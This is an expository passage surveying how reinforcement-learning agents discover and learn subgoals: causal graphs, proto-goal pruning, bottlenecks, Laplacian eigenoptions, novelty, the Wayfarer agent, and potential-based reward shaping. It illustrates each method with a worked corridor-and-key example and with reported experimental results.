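COCOA can credit the step that takes the key, but it does not produce a map of what the key is needed for. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that learns such a map. It is a causal graph, with an arrow from one variable to another if the value of one affects the other at the next step. Their method, CDHRL, builds the graph in rounds:

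1. At first the agent controls only its own actions. It acts at random and learns which variables its actions affect.
2. For each variable whose causes it controls, the agent trains skills that raise and lower the variable. If the skills succeed often enough, it treats the variable as controllable.
3. It uses these skills to set controllable variables to random values and records how the other variables respond.
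4. It adds the arrows it finds in these records and returns to step 2. When it finds no new arrows, it drops the variables it still can't control.

To find the arrows, the agent samples many possible graphs and checks how well each predicts the recorded changes. It raises the probability of arrows that appear in the better graphs and keeps those whose probability exceeds 80%.

Peng and colleagues tested CDHRL on 2D-Minecraft, a simplified version of the game on a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent collects materials and crafts tools. The agent gets a reward only for obtaining a diamond, which requires crafting a long chain of tools first. Averaged over 8 trials, CDHRL learned faster than the other methods, even counting the steps it spent building the graph. Three of the other methods almost never obtained the diamond in their first million steps, including one whose useless subgoals the researchers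 had removed by hand. CDHRL also did best in Eden, a survival game whose only reward signal is a penalty for dying.

Another comparison supports the case for interventions. Peng and colleagues trained the same graph learner separately on data from random actions and data from the agent's skills, and the skill data produced a more accurate graph. Random actions rarely produce a stone pickaxe, so they provide few examples of what one makes possible.

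In CDHRL, the graph shows what the agent can control but not which variable to investigate next. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the final goal. The effect of a subgoal A is

effect(A) = E[G | do(A = 1), do(B = 0)] − E[G | do(A = 0), do(B = 0)]

Here G is 1 if the agent has attained the final goal after a set number of steps and 0 otherwise, and B is a set, possibly empty, of other subgoals that the agent is kept from attaining. The lamp's effect is then 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, and the key's is above 0.67. B matters when there is more than one way to succeed. With the red and blue keys, the red key's effect looks small if the agent can find the blue one instead. Keeping the agent from getting the blue key reveals the red key's full effect.

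Khorasani and colleagues' graph distinguishes subgoals that need all of their causes from those that need only one. A pickaxe, for example, needs both wood and stone. An agent that learns to get stone and watches what follows will probably not discover the pickaxe. The method keeps intervening on stone when it adds wood, so the pickaxe appears as a result of the two together.

To find the causes of a subgoal, Khorasani and colleagues use a weighted sum of the subgoals the agent has already attained to predict whether it will attain this one at the next step. They add a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero, and treat the subgoals that keep a positive weight as causes. The method can't identify every cause. If a tool needs both wood and a workbench, and the workbench needs wood, the agent always gets wood before the workbench, so it can't tell whether the tool needs wood directly.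 This does little harm, because the agent has to get the wood anyway.

Compared with the graph learner in CDHRL, theirs made fewer errors in 2D-Minecraft, 12.3 against 19.8 on average. It added far fewer false arrows (6.3 against 15.6) but missed somewhat more real ones (6.0 against 4.2). Khorasani and colleagues also measured how long each method took to reach a 50% success rate:

| Method | Minutes |
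|---|---|
| CDHRL | 352.3 |
| Two-level agent with useless subgoals removed by hand | 133.8 |
| New method, candidates in random order | 38.1 |
| New method, candidates ranked by effect | 33.7 |

The new method was about ten times as fast as CDHRL, but ranking the candidates saved only 4.4 minutes. Most of the gain came from other parts of the method, including the new way of learning the graph. The figures also include computing time, so they do not measure how much less experience the agent needed.

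In theory, ranking should matter more as tasks get larger. If n subgoals form a tree in which each leads to b others, the training needed with a random order grows at least as fast as n²b, while the training needed with the ranked order grows no faster than b·log²(n). This assumes that the agent finds the arrows without error and can learn every subgoal that comes within reach.

Both methods need someone to provide the variables. In 2D-Minecraft, these are the contents of the agent's backpack, separated into wood, stone, iron and so on. An agent that sees only camera images would first have to extract them, and if "has the key" is not among them, neither method can draw an arrow from it. But the ranked version of the new method lost only a little performance when 20% of the variables were missing.

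Khorasani and colleagues also assume that a subgoal stays attained, which would not hold for a key that breaks after one use. This assumption lets them treat a skill that reliably attains a subgoal as an intervention on that subgoal. The treatment is only approximately right, because an agent that fetches the key also ends up at −4 with less time left, whereas handing it the key would change nothing else.

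### Dropping what the agent cannot influence

A less demanding test checks only whether the agent can influence a feature. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a long list of yes-or-no features, called proto-goals. A designer can write this list without knowing how to solve the task, for example by including every word that might appear in a game's messages. The agent then drops features it has never observed, can't reach or can't control.

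To test for control, the agent estimates two values for each feature g. V_seek is the value of trying to bring g about, with a reward of 1 when it happens. V_avoid is the value of trying to prevent it, with a reward of −1 when it happens. Averaged over states, the measure of control is

control(g) = V_seek(g) − (−V_avoid(g))

From the start of the corridor, an agent that seeks the key gets it on the fourth step, so V_seek is 0.9³ = 0.73. An agent that avoids the key never gets it, so V_avoid is 0 and the difference is 0.73. If the caretaker opens the door at random times, an agent that seeks an open door finds it open just as often as one that doesn't, so the difference is zero. Bagaria and colleagues first tested the measure on a timer and randomly flickering pixels in small test worlds, and it classified both correctly given enough data. In their large experiments, they dropped features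 that scored below 0.1.

A lamp with a switch would pass this test, because the agent can turn it on or leave it off. But control alone doesn't show that a feature causes reward. Bagaria and colleagues favour features associated with reward, but they measure only the average reward at the moment the agent attains the feature. This is zero for both the key and the lamp. Their agent would pursue both at first because they are new, then pursue them less as it attained them more often.

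Even so, the pruned list helped the agent explore. In one experiment, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid had to pick up a passenger and got a reward only for dropping them off at the correct one of four places. The list had 34 features, one for each possible position of the taxi, of the passenger and of the destination. The agent began with goals for its own position, then moved on to goals for the passenger's position. Over 20 runs, it solved the task reliably and learned faster than plain Q-learning with occasional random actions.

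Bagaria and colleagues also used a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in which the player has to push a word into place to create a new way of winning. Their proto-goal agent learned to solve it within 200 million frames. Agent57 made no progress in that time, though it could solve the level when trained for up to a billion frames. The proto-goal agent had an advantage because its designers gave it a list of useful features, but the list alone would not have been enough. Without pruning, impossible combinations of features, such as being in two places at once, displaced the useful goals, because a combination that never occurs always counts as new.

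### When a sign is still useful

The taxi agent always dropped the passenger's destination from its list of subgoals, because nothing it does can change the destination during an episode. But it still needs the destination to decide where to drive. An agent should keep a feature in its description of the state even after dropping it as a subgoal, because it may need that feature to choose its actions.

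The same applies to the lamp. Suppose the agent's gripper sometimes fails to pick up the key, and only the lamp shows whether the agent is holding it. Without the lamp, the agent would discover a failed grasp only at the locked door, and would waste 12 steps walking there and back. With the lamp, it can try again immediately. If the agent turned the lamp on with the switch, it would lose this information, because the lamp would be lit with or without the key.

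## Finding subgoals before any reward has been seen

The agent in the corridor reached the goal in 20 of its first 100 episodes by stepping at random. In a corridor ten times as long, the shortest route takes 120 steps, but an agent stepping at random needs 9,720 on average. If each episode stops after 500 steps, the agent will almost never reach the goal, so comparing returns won't help it find the key.

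Before an agent has seen any reward, it still has a record of the states it visited and their order. From this record it can work out which states connect different parts of the environment, which features change slowly, and which states are new to it. It can use any of these to choose subgoals.

### Bottlenecks

In many tasks, an agent has to pass through a small set of states, such as the doorway between two rooms, to reach a much larger region. Researchers call these states bottlenecks. To find them, the agent treats its record as a graph, with a node for each state and a connection wherever one action leads from one state to another. A state's betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other states:

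b(v) = Σ w(s, t) × σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

The sum runs over every start s and every end t other than v. Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those paths that pass through v. Klissarov and colleagues note that Şimşek and Barto, who proposed this measure for finding options, set the weight w(s, t) to the reward the agent can expect on the way from s to t. Before the agent has seen any reward, these weights would all be zero, so it has to set them to 1.

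Suppose a doorway in the middle of a wall joins two rooms of 4 × 5 cells. All paths from one room to the other go through the doorway, so it scores 20 × 20 = 400 in each direction, or 800 in total. A cell in a far corner scores less than 5.

Betweenness works poorly in the corridor. On a plain map of the nine cells, the door has six cells on one side and two on the other, so it scores 6 × 2 in each direction, or 24 in total. The starting cell has four cells on each side and scores 32. The key's cell scores zero because it is at the end of the corridor.

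The key doesn't stand out on the map because the map records only the agent's position. If the state includes the key, there are 15 states, six without it and nine with it, in a chain that runs from the locked door back to the key and then out to the goal. The state just after the agent takes the key now scores 48. But being at the door with the key scores only 30, the same as the starting state, and the top score of 58 goes to being at cell −2 with the key, where nothing happens. The agent can't go around any state in a chain, so betweenness measures only how close a state is to the middle.

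Q-Cut, an older method that Klissarov and colleagues also describe, looks for the weakest set of connections between a start and a target. It can't single out the door either, because every connection along the route is equally weak. It needs a target too, which an agent without rewards doesn't have. Both methods usually require an explicit graph of the states, so they scale poorly to environments with many states.

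### Slowly varying features

The same graph can show which features change slowly as the agent moves around. A matrix called the graph Laplacian captures this:

L = D − A

The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each pair of states with a direct connection and a 0 for every other pair. D is a diagonal matrix that gives each state's number of connections. If f assigns a number to every state, then

fᵀLf = Σ (f(s) − f(s′))²

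where the sum covers each connected pair once. The result is small if neighbouring states have similar values. An eigenvector of L is an assignment e that L only rescales, so that Le = λe. Its eigenvalue λ measures how sharply e changes between neighbours. The smallest eigenvalue is zero and belongs to an eigenvector with the same value everywhere. The eigenvectors after it are the slowest-varying features of the environment.

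Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned these eigenvectors into options, which they call eigenoptions. While the agent learns an option, it gets an intrinsic reward, a learning signal it generates for itself, equal to the change in the eigenvector:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

The option stops when the agent can't increase this reward any further. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so each eigenvector yields two options, one that raises its value and one that lowers it.

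The first two non-constant eigenvectors for the corridor have these values, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The calculation treats every connection as two-way, although the agent can't put the key back.

| State | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| +2, no key | −0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0, no key (start) | −0.87 | 0.50 |
| −4, key just taken | −0.21 | −0.91 |
| −3, key | 0.00 | −1.00 |
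| +2, key | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| +4 (goal) | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The first eigenvector rises along the whole route, so an agent following the option that raises it fetches the key and walks to the goal. The agent gets a small intrinsic reward at every step instead of waiting twelve steps for the task reward. If it follows the option that lowers the second eigenvector, it fetches the key and stops one step later, at −3. The other two options don't help at the start, because they take the agent to the locked door and leave it there.

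To compute these values, the agent needs the complete graph, but an agent that has visited every state has already found the reward. In practice, it has to start with a partial graph. If it has seen only the six states without the key, the slowest eigenvector has its extremes at the locked door and state −3. One of the agent's two options therefore takes it to state −3, where the next random step has an even chance of picking up the key. The options are useful at this stage because they take the agent to the edge of the states it has seen. When it reaches a new state, it adds that state to the graph and computes new eigenvectors.

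To measure how much eigenoptions help exploration, Machado and colleagues calculated the average number of steps an agent needs to get from one random state to another when it chooses at random among single steps and options. The first few eigenoptions increased this number, but with enough of them it fell well below the number for single steps alone. In a grid of four rooms, options that led only to doorways also increased it. One such option can undo dozens of single steps, so the agent kept moving between doorways and rarely reached the corners. Eigenoptions do more than find bottlenecks. In the same grid, the first four all ended elsewhere, and only the fifth stopped at a doorway.

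These experiments used grids small enough for the researchers to write down the whole matrix. With a million states, the matrix would have a trillion entries, and the time needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of states. Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, instead trained a neural network to approximate the eigenvectors from images. Training penalises each of the network's outputs for changing between one state and the next, and penalises outputs that duplicate each other. Without the second penalty, every output could become the same constant.

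Klissarov and Machado's agent first learned the options and then used them to explore while it learned the task. Accurate stopping rules are hard to learn with neural networks, so each option had a 10% chance of stopping at every step. The test tasks were a grid of nine rooms, a maze and a small Rubik's cube, all presented as images. Across 30 random seeds, the agent performed well on all three, even counting the steps it spent learning its options. Some rival exploration methods never found a reward. The agent used its options only to explore, so it did not learn which ones led to reward.

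### Novelty

An agent can also reward itself for reaching states it has rarely visited. A common bonus is

r(s) = 1 / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A video game almost never shows exactly the same image twice, so a plain count would make every image new. Agents that learn from images therefore train a network to estimate the bonus, giving similar images similar values.

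The bonus makes an agent explore but does not give it a subgoal. For that, Klissarov and colleagues describe relative novelty, which divides the average novelty of the next few states by that of the last few. Suppose the agent has visited each state without the key 100 times and takes the key for the first time. The states before it have a novelty of 0.1 and the states after it a novelty of 1, so taking the key scores 10. This picks out the key much more clearly than betweenness did. The agent has to make taking the key a subgoal early, though, because the score falls to 1 after 100 visits to the states beyond it.

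Relative novelty identifies a moment, but the agent still has to decide which parts of it to reproduce. Many methods make the whole state the subgoal. If the agent first took the key with three lives left and an enemy on the right, it then tries to reproduce those details too. It may need a separate option for every combination of details, and some combinations may never occur again.

### Subgoals made of a few features

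Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, built an agent that works out which features made a state new and ignores the rest. In each round, the agent goes to one of its existing subgoals and explores from there, guided by novelty and any task reward. It then looks for a state whose novelty is more than one standard deviation above the running average and compares it with familiar states from the same stretch of exploration.

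In substitution, the simpler of two comparisons, the agent replaces one feature of the new state with its value from a familiar state, then estimates the novelty again. If the novelty drops by more than a set threshold, the agent keeps the feature.

Suppose the new state in the corridor is "−3 with the key", with a novelty of 1, and the familiar state is "−2 without the key", with a novelty of 0.1. Removing the key gives "−3 without the key", which the agent has visited 100 times. The novelty falls by 0.9, so the key matters to the novelty. Changing the position instead gives "−2 with the key", which the agent has never visited, so the novelty stays high and the position doesn't matter.

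Substitution fails when features depend on each other, like the key and the lamp. Removing only the key leaves a lit lamp without a key, and switching off only the lamp leaves a key without a lit lamp. The agent has never seen either combination, so the novelty stays high in both cases and the agent would discard both features.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this problem. Starting from the familiar state, one adds the features of the new state one at a time and records how much each addition changes the novelty. The average change over all possible orders is the feature's Shapley value:

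ψᵢ = average of [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

B is the set of features already added, and v is the novelty of the resulting state. The key or the lamp, whichever is added first, raises the novelty from 0.1 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets half of that 0.9 increase, or 0.45, and the position gets zero. The agent therefore keeps both the key and the lamp in the subgoal, so it can't attain the subgoal just by turning on the lamp with a switch.

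Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for an image, so Bagaria and colleagues approximate them with DeepSHAP, which assigns each pixel a share of the novelty. The agent then averages these shares over each object in the image.

The agent then builds a subgoal classifier, which tests whether a state matches the new state on the chosen features alone. It trains a new option to reach states that pass this test. When choosing an option, the agent favours those that have brought task reward or that end in states worth exploring further.

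Bagaria and colleagues tested the agent on three tasks with images and rare rewards:

- KeyCorridor, a grid of rooms where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door;
- VisualTaxi, a larger version of the taxi task, with a 10 × 10 grid and eight destinations;
- *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps across many rooms.

In the first two tasks, the agent gets a reward only for completing the task, so it gets no reward for picking up the key or the passenger.

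The new agent had a higher final score than three other agents on all three tasks, averaged over five random seeds. R2D2 is a standard deep learning agent that explores by occasionally taking random actions. CFN adds a novelty bonus but has no options. Pixel Equality discovers subgoals in the same way as the new agent but tests whether the entire image matches. CFN did better than R2D2. Pixel Equality beat CFN on KeyCorridor but did worse on the other two tasks.

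An agent that reaches its subgoals more often also explores more and may find better ones, so this comparison mixes two effects. Bagaria and colleagues separated them by collecting a fixed set of new states from *Montezuma's Revenge* in advance. Each method built its own classifiers for these states and then only had to learn to reach them. Over four seeds, the agent with selected features had a final score of about 1,100, while Pixel Equality scored zero. This is good evidence that the choice of features itself matters, though it comes from only one game.

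In *Montezuma's Revenge*, classifiers matched a median of 71.4 states, with a reported spread of 11. One classifier required only that the player be in a certain part of the screen, so it applied in many rooms. Another required the player to pick up a key with exactly one life left, though a useful subgoal would not depend on the number of lives. The number of options grew quickly at first and began to level off at around 200.

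The agent relies on other software to find the candidate features. For the two grid tasks, software that traces outlines divides the image into objects. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Bagaria and colleagues used Segment Anything, a large model that other researchers had trained to separate objects in photographs. Both methods favour subgoals that involve visible objects. Some of the discovered subgoals depended on moving enemies that the agent can't control. Bagaria and colleagues suggest removing those subgoals with a test for control like the proto-goal agent's.

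### Learning slow features and skills together

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) extends the Laplacian approach with an agent called Wayfarer. It learns features, options and the task at the same time, using a separate network for each and training all three on the same record of experience. At first, it has no useful options. As the options improve, they take the agent to new places, and the new experience improves both the features and the options.

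Wayfarer learns six features and discards the constant one. For each of the other five, it has one option that raises the feature and one that lowers it, making ten in total. An option has a 20% chance of stopping at each step, so it lasts five steps on average. A third network, the main one, estimates how much task reward will follow from each option and each single action. This is the largest difference from Klissarov and Machado's agent, which chose its options at random.

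The agent may be unable to influence a slowly varying feature. In the Atari game *Freeway*, the player moves up and down to cross a road. When Lintunen and Machado trained the features on the raw images, the slowest feature tracked the two slowest cars. An option for raising that feature would collect intrinsic reward whatever the agent did.

Wayfarer reduces this problem with a second training task. The feature network takes two images from the same episode, a few steps apart, and predicts the first action the agent took between them. Because the player's position helps with this prediction and the cars don't, the network learns to represent what the agent controls. The Laplacian features draw on the same representation. With this addition, the slowest feature in *Freeway* followed the player's height on the screen. The main network processes the images separately, so it can still use the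 cars to decide when to cross.

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, with the same settings for all ten. They ran each game five times for 200 million frames. Two of the comparison agents, Rainbow and IQN, also learn from a single copy of the game. The third, DreamerV3, learns a model of the game and plays several copies at once. These are the median scores for six of the games:

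| Game | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| *Venture* | 1,188 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,464 | 0 | −41 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| *Beam Rider* | 16,927 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| *Skiing* | −4,337 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |

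Wayfarer's median score across all runs was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. It beat Rainbow and IQN overall and roughly matched DreamerV3. The gains came from games where rewards are hard to find. Wayfarer did worse than all three in *Beam Rider*, and in *Skiing* it did worse than random play, which scores −17,098.

Lintunen and Machado describe Wayfarer as the best single-stream agent on these games, meaning agents that learn from one copy of the game. They base this on a comparison with Rainbow and IQN, both from 2018. The Rainbow and IQN scores came from published runs in which the agents had fewer actions to choose from and received direct information about lost lives. These somewhat easier conditions may have raised their scores, so Wayfarer's real advantage over them could be larger.

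Removing parts of Wayfarer helps show what its options contribute. In these tests, each version played each game three times for 100 million frames. The full agent's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, but its mean score was only 1.21 times as high, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the measure. The full agent also did better overall than a version trained without the action-prediction task. A version that used options only to explore did well in the games that are hardest to explore, but did worse than the full agent overall. This suggests that the agent benefits from learning which options lead to reward, although this version also explored differently.

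Some options became long and complex skills. Lintunen and Machado switched off the stopping rule to see where each option led. In *Private Eye*, after 6% of the training, one option took the detective to a gun needed for the case. Reaching it with single actions would take about 600 correct choices. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent could reach the key by combining a handful of options instead of choosing about 70 single actions. Two options from this room also worked in rooms the agent had never entered, where they used ladders and ropes and avoided skulls. Lintunen and Machado call these examples anecdotal because they chose which options to show.

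The Laplacian features in *Montezuma's Revenge* responded strongly to pixels that showed keys and doors. This is probably because, as in the corridor, taking the key connects two large groups of states that have few other connections, so a slowly varying feature has to change between them. The agent can therefore represent the key without having learned that it leads to reward.

### Relevance and timing

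Researchers disagree about whether an agent should derive its subgoals from reward. Lintunen and Machado argue that methods based on reward have nothing to learn from when rewards are rare. They also object to subgoals supplied by a designer, because supplying them assumes what the agent is supposed to discover. An agent that learns the layout of its environment can start finding subgoals immediately, and its skills remain useful if the reward later moves.

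Most subgoals found from structure or novelty may have nothing to do with the task. Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, note that an early Laplacian method produced thousands of candidates for the first screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and only rules of thumb specific to the game could pick out the useful ones. Their own method needs no graph of the environment because it looks for clusters and unusual events in the agent's recent experience. In their grid example with a key and a car, however, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the key, so it doesn't have to discover the key's importance without reward.

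Useless subgoals also slow the agent down, because it spends time learning to reach them and then has more options to choose from. If the corridor had 50 side passages, each with a different coloured stone at the end, every stone would be new and every passage would have its own slow feature. An agent that ignored reward would have no reason to prefer the key to the stones. Relying only on reward would rule out the stones, but the agent would first have to find the key and reach the goal by chance.

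One compromise is to include rewards in the description of the environment's structure. Klissarov and colleagues describe a variant of the Laplacian in which the distance between states depends on both connections and rewards. An agent using options derived from it explores differently around areas with negative rewards. But until the agent encounters a reward, this method provides no more information than the ordinary Laplacian.

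Both 2026 systems propose subgoals based on structure or novelty, then use reward to choose among them. Wayfarer's results support this division, since the version that never learned the options' values did worse overall. But the agent needs to find some reward before it can make that choice. In *Pitfall!*, Wayfarer learned to cross a deadly puddle, leap over holes and travel underground within the first 20% of its training. It never scored above zero, so it had little information about which of these skills were worth using.

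## Turning a feature into a subtask

Once an agent has identified the key as a likely means to the goal, it needs a learning problem in which getting the key counts as success. The simplest way to create one is to give the agent a bonus reward each time it takes the key.

### Why a plain bonus fails

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of the result, in which the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on half of each circle and received no penalty on the other half. The overview *Reinforcement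 Learning* (2024) gives a similar example of a soccer agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

The same thing can happen in the corridor if the agent can put the key down. Suppose it gets a bonus of 0.5 each time it takes the key. At −4, it can put the key down, step right and step back, which earns the bonus again every three steps. Repeating this forever is worth 1.49 and walking to the goal is worth 0.48, so the best policy under the new reward never opens the door. A bonus below 0.16 would avoid this, but a designer can't work out that limit without already knowing how much the goal is worth from −4.

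### Potential-based shaping

The cure is to charge the agent for losing what it got paid for gaining. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, do this with a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. A step from s to s′ earns the additional reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding a guiding reward of any kind is called reward shaping, and this form is potential-based shaping. Over three steps, the discounted additional rewards come to

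[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. An episode of T steps therefore adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero in every final state, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. In an episode that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the total is the same. Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

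In the corridor, let Φ be 0.5 in every state in which the agent has the key, and 0 in all other states and at the goal. The shaping rewards are then:

| Step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Taking the key | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| Any further step with the key | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 |
| Putting the key down | 0 − 0.5 = −0.50 |
| Stepping into the goal | 0 − 0.5 = −0.50 |

On the shortest route, the agent takes the key on the fourth step, which is worth 0.33 after discounting. The next seven steps cost 0.17 and the last one costs 0.16, so the total is zero, and the return from the start is still 0.31. Putting the key down and taking it again now loses 0.14 per round. These are the values of the two policies for an agent at −4 that has just taken the key:

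| Policy | No bonus | Plain bonus of 0.5 | Potential of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Put the key down and take it again, forever | 0 | 1.49 | −0.50 |

The potential lowers both values by 0.5, so the value of walking to the goal is still higher by 0.48. In general, if q(s, a) is the value of an action under the original reward, its value with shaping is q(s, a) − Φ(s). The potential Φ(s) depends only on the current state, so shaping doesn't change how the actions in each state rank.

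Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of additional reward can guarantee the same best policy, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. A plain bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, as it is in the original corridor, where the agent can't put the key down.

The rule that final states must have zero potential is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains that shaping adds a state's potential to the reward, then subtracts it on the next step. There is no next step when an episode ends, so if the last state kept its potential, an agent might do best to take the key, end the episode early and keep the added reward.

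A potential can encode several subgoals in order. Klassen describes a test by Ng and colleagues in which an agent has to visit four numbered flags and then the goal, and loses a point at every step. If the direct route to the goal takes about t steps and the agent has visited n flags, the potential is

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

With t = 40, the potential rises from −36 to −28 when the agent visits the first flag. This assumes the state includes the number of flags visited. If it doesn't, the potential can depend on the history of visited states instead, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the guarantee still holds.

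An agent that discovers subgoals as it learns will also benefit from revising its potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classic guarantee covers only a fixed potential. Later work extended it to potentials that change with time, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). The same paper reports that one group proposed a method for converting any bonus into potential form, but another group later showed that the conversion can change the best policy. The second group instead proposed shrinking the bonus to zero during training.

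### What shaping does to learning

Since shaping doesn't change the best policy, its only possible benefit is faster learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the speedup by showing that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial value estimates equal the potential. In the corridor, giving the key a potential of 0.5 is equivalent to starting with an estimate of 0.5 for every state with the key. With α = 1, stepping left at −3 gets a value of 0.45 the first time the agent takes the key, even if it has never reached the goal. Plain TD learning needed eight successful episodes to credit that step.

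A better guess for Φ helps more. If Φ equals the value function of the best policy, every correct step in the corridor earns a total of zero and every wrong step earns less. At the start, a step to the right immediately earns −0.06, so the agent can tell after one step that the move was wrong. But an agent that already had this potential would have nothing left to learn. A bad guess slows learning. An agent that put the potential on the lamp instead of the key would press the switch first and need many episodes to correct its estimates.

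Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much these choices matter. They used PPO to train an agent that saw only nearby cells on a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to find the single opening in a line of wall or lava. One version paid a plain bonus for every step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, like the reward in the bicycle experiment, and the other used the same distance as a potential. The agent learned the task in 17 of 20 runs with the potential and in none of 20 with the plain bonus. Agents trained with the plain bonus went round in loops in almost every episode.

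Straight-line distance was still a poor guide when used as a potential. On the lava grid, the average success rate over training was 45% with that potential and 56% with no shaping, a difference well within the noise. A potential based on the shortest path around the obstacles raised the rate to 84%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that the unshaped agent failed mainly because it couldn't find the opening, and the shortest path leads through it. They had to compute this path from a full map, which an agent discovering its own subgoals would not have.

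Shaping also made the agent die more often early in training. In the first 500,000 steps, it died in the lava in 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential, against 23% without shaping. Both potentials were negative everywhere except in final states, where they had to be zero. Stepping into lava therefore raised the potential to zero, which gave a shaping reward of about 0.5 halfway along the route, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Dying and reaching the goal bring the same total shaping reward over a whole episode, so a fully trained agent has no reason to enter the lava. But an untrained agent learns from single steps, so the larger immediate reward makes lava look attractive.

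When Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave the agent a smaller view on the grid with the wall, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 runs without shaping learned. They could not explain this failure. The study covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm, but it shows that a potential with a perfect guarantee can still do harm during training.

### General value functions

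Shaping also leaves the agent with a single policy for the whole task. That policy doesn't stop when the agent has the key, so the agent can't use it as a skill in another corridor. To learn the option "fetch the key", the agent needs a separate subtask.

Sutton and colleagues write such subtasks as general value functions. For an option that starts in state s and stops at step K, the value is

v(s) = E[c(S₁) + γc(S₂) + … + γᴷ⁻¹c(S_K) + γᴷ⁻¹z(S_K) | S₀ = s]

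This extends the ordinary value function in three ways:

- the cumulant c is the signal that the agent adds up, which may or may not be the reward;
- the option's stopping rule can end the sum before the episode ends;
- the stopping value z is an amount the agent receives once, for the state in which it stops.

The cumulant and the stopping value define the subtask. The agent then looks for the policy and stopping rule that maximize v. Together, these form an option. The stopping value counts only within the subtask and doesn't change the main task's reward, so the agent can't collect it there by looping through the same states.

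Most subtasks in the literature fit this form and differ only in the cumulant and the stopping value:

| Subtask | Cumulant | Stopping value |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to a feature | −1 per step | 0 where the feature is present, −∞ elsewhere |
| Eigenoption | change in an eigenvector | 0 |
| Reward-respecting subtask | the task reward | estimated value of the state, plus a bonus for the feature |

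A penalty on the way to the key shows the difference. Suppose the agent loses 1 point when it enters a puddle in cell −2, and a side passage around the puddle adds four steps. A shortest-path subtask counts only steps, so the agent learns to walk through the puddle. An eigenoption's signal depends only on how the states connect, so it doesn't include the penalty either. In other tasks, the agent maximises a signal such as the novelty of what it sees or the change in an image's pixels, and it might even seek out the puddle. All of these can produce a skill that reaches the key reliably but that a sensible planner would never use.

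### The reward-respecting subtask

Sutton and colleagues keep the task reward as the cumulant, so the puddle costs as much in the subtask as in the main task. The stopping value then has to make the agent want the key. For feature i it is

zᵢ(s) = w·x(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + w̄ᵢxᵢ(s)

The first term, w·x(s), is the agent's usual estimate of the state's value. The second term removes what feature i currently contributes to that estimate. The third puts the feature back with a higher weight w̄ᵢ, called the bonus weight. This weight is one of the largest values that wᵢ takes over time. The agent therefore gets (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s) more than the usual estimate for stopping in s. This stopping bonus is zero if the feature is absent.

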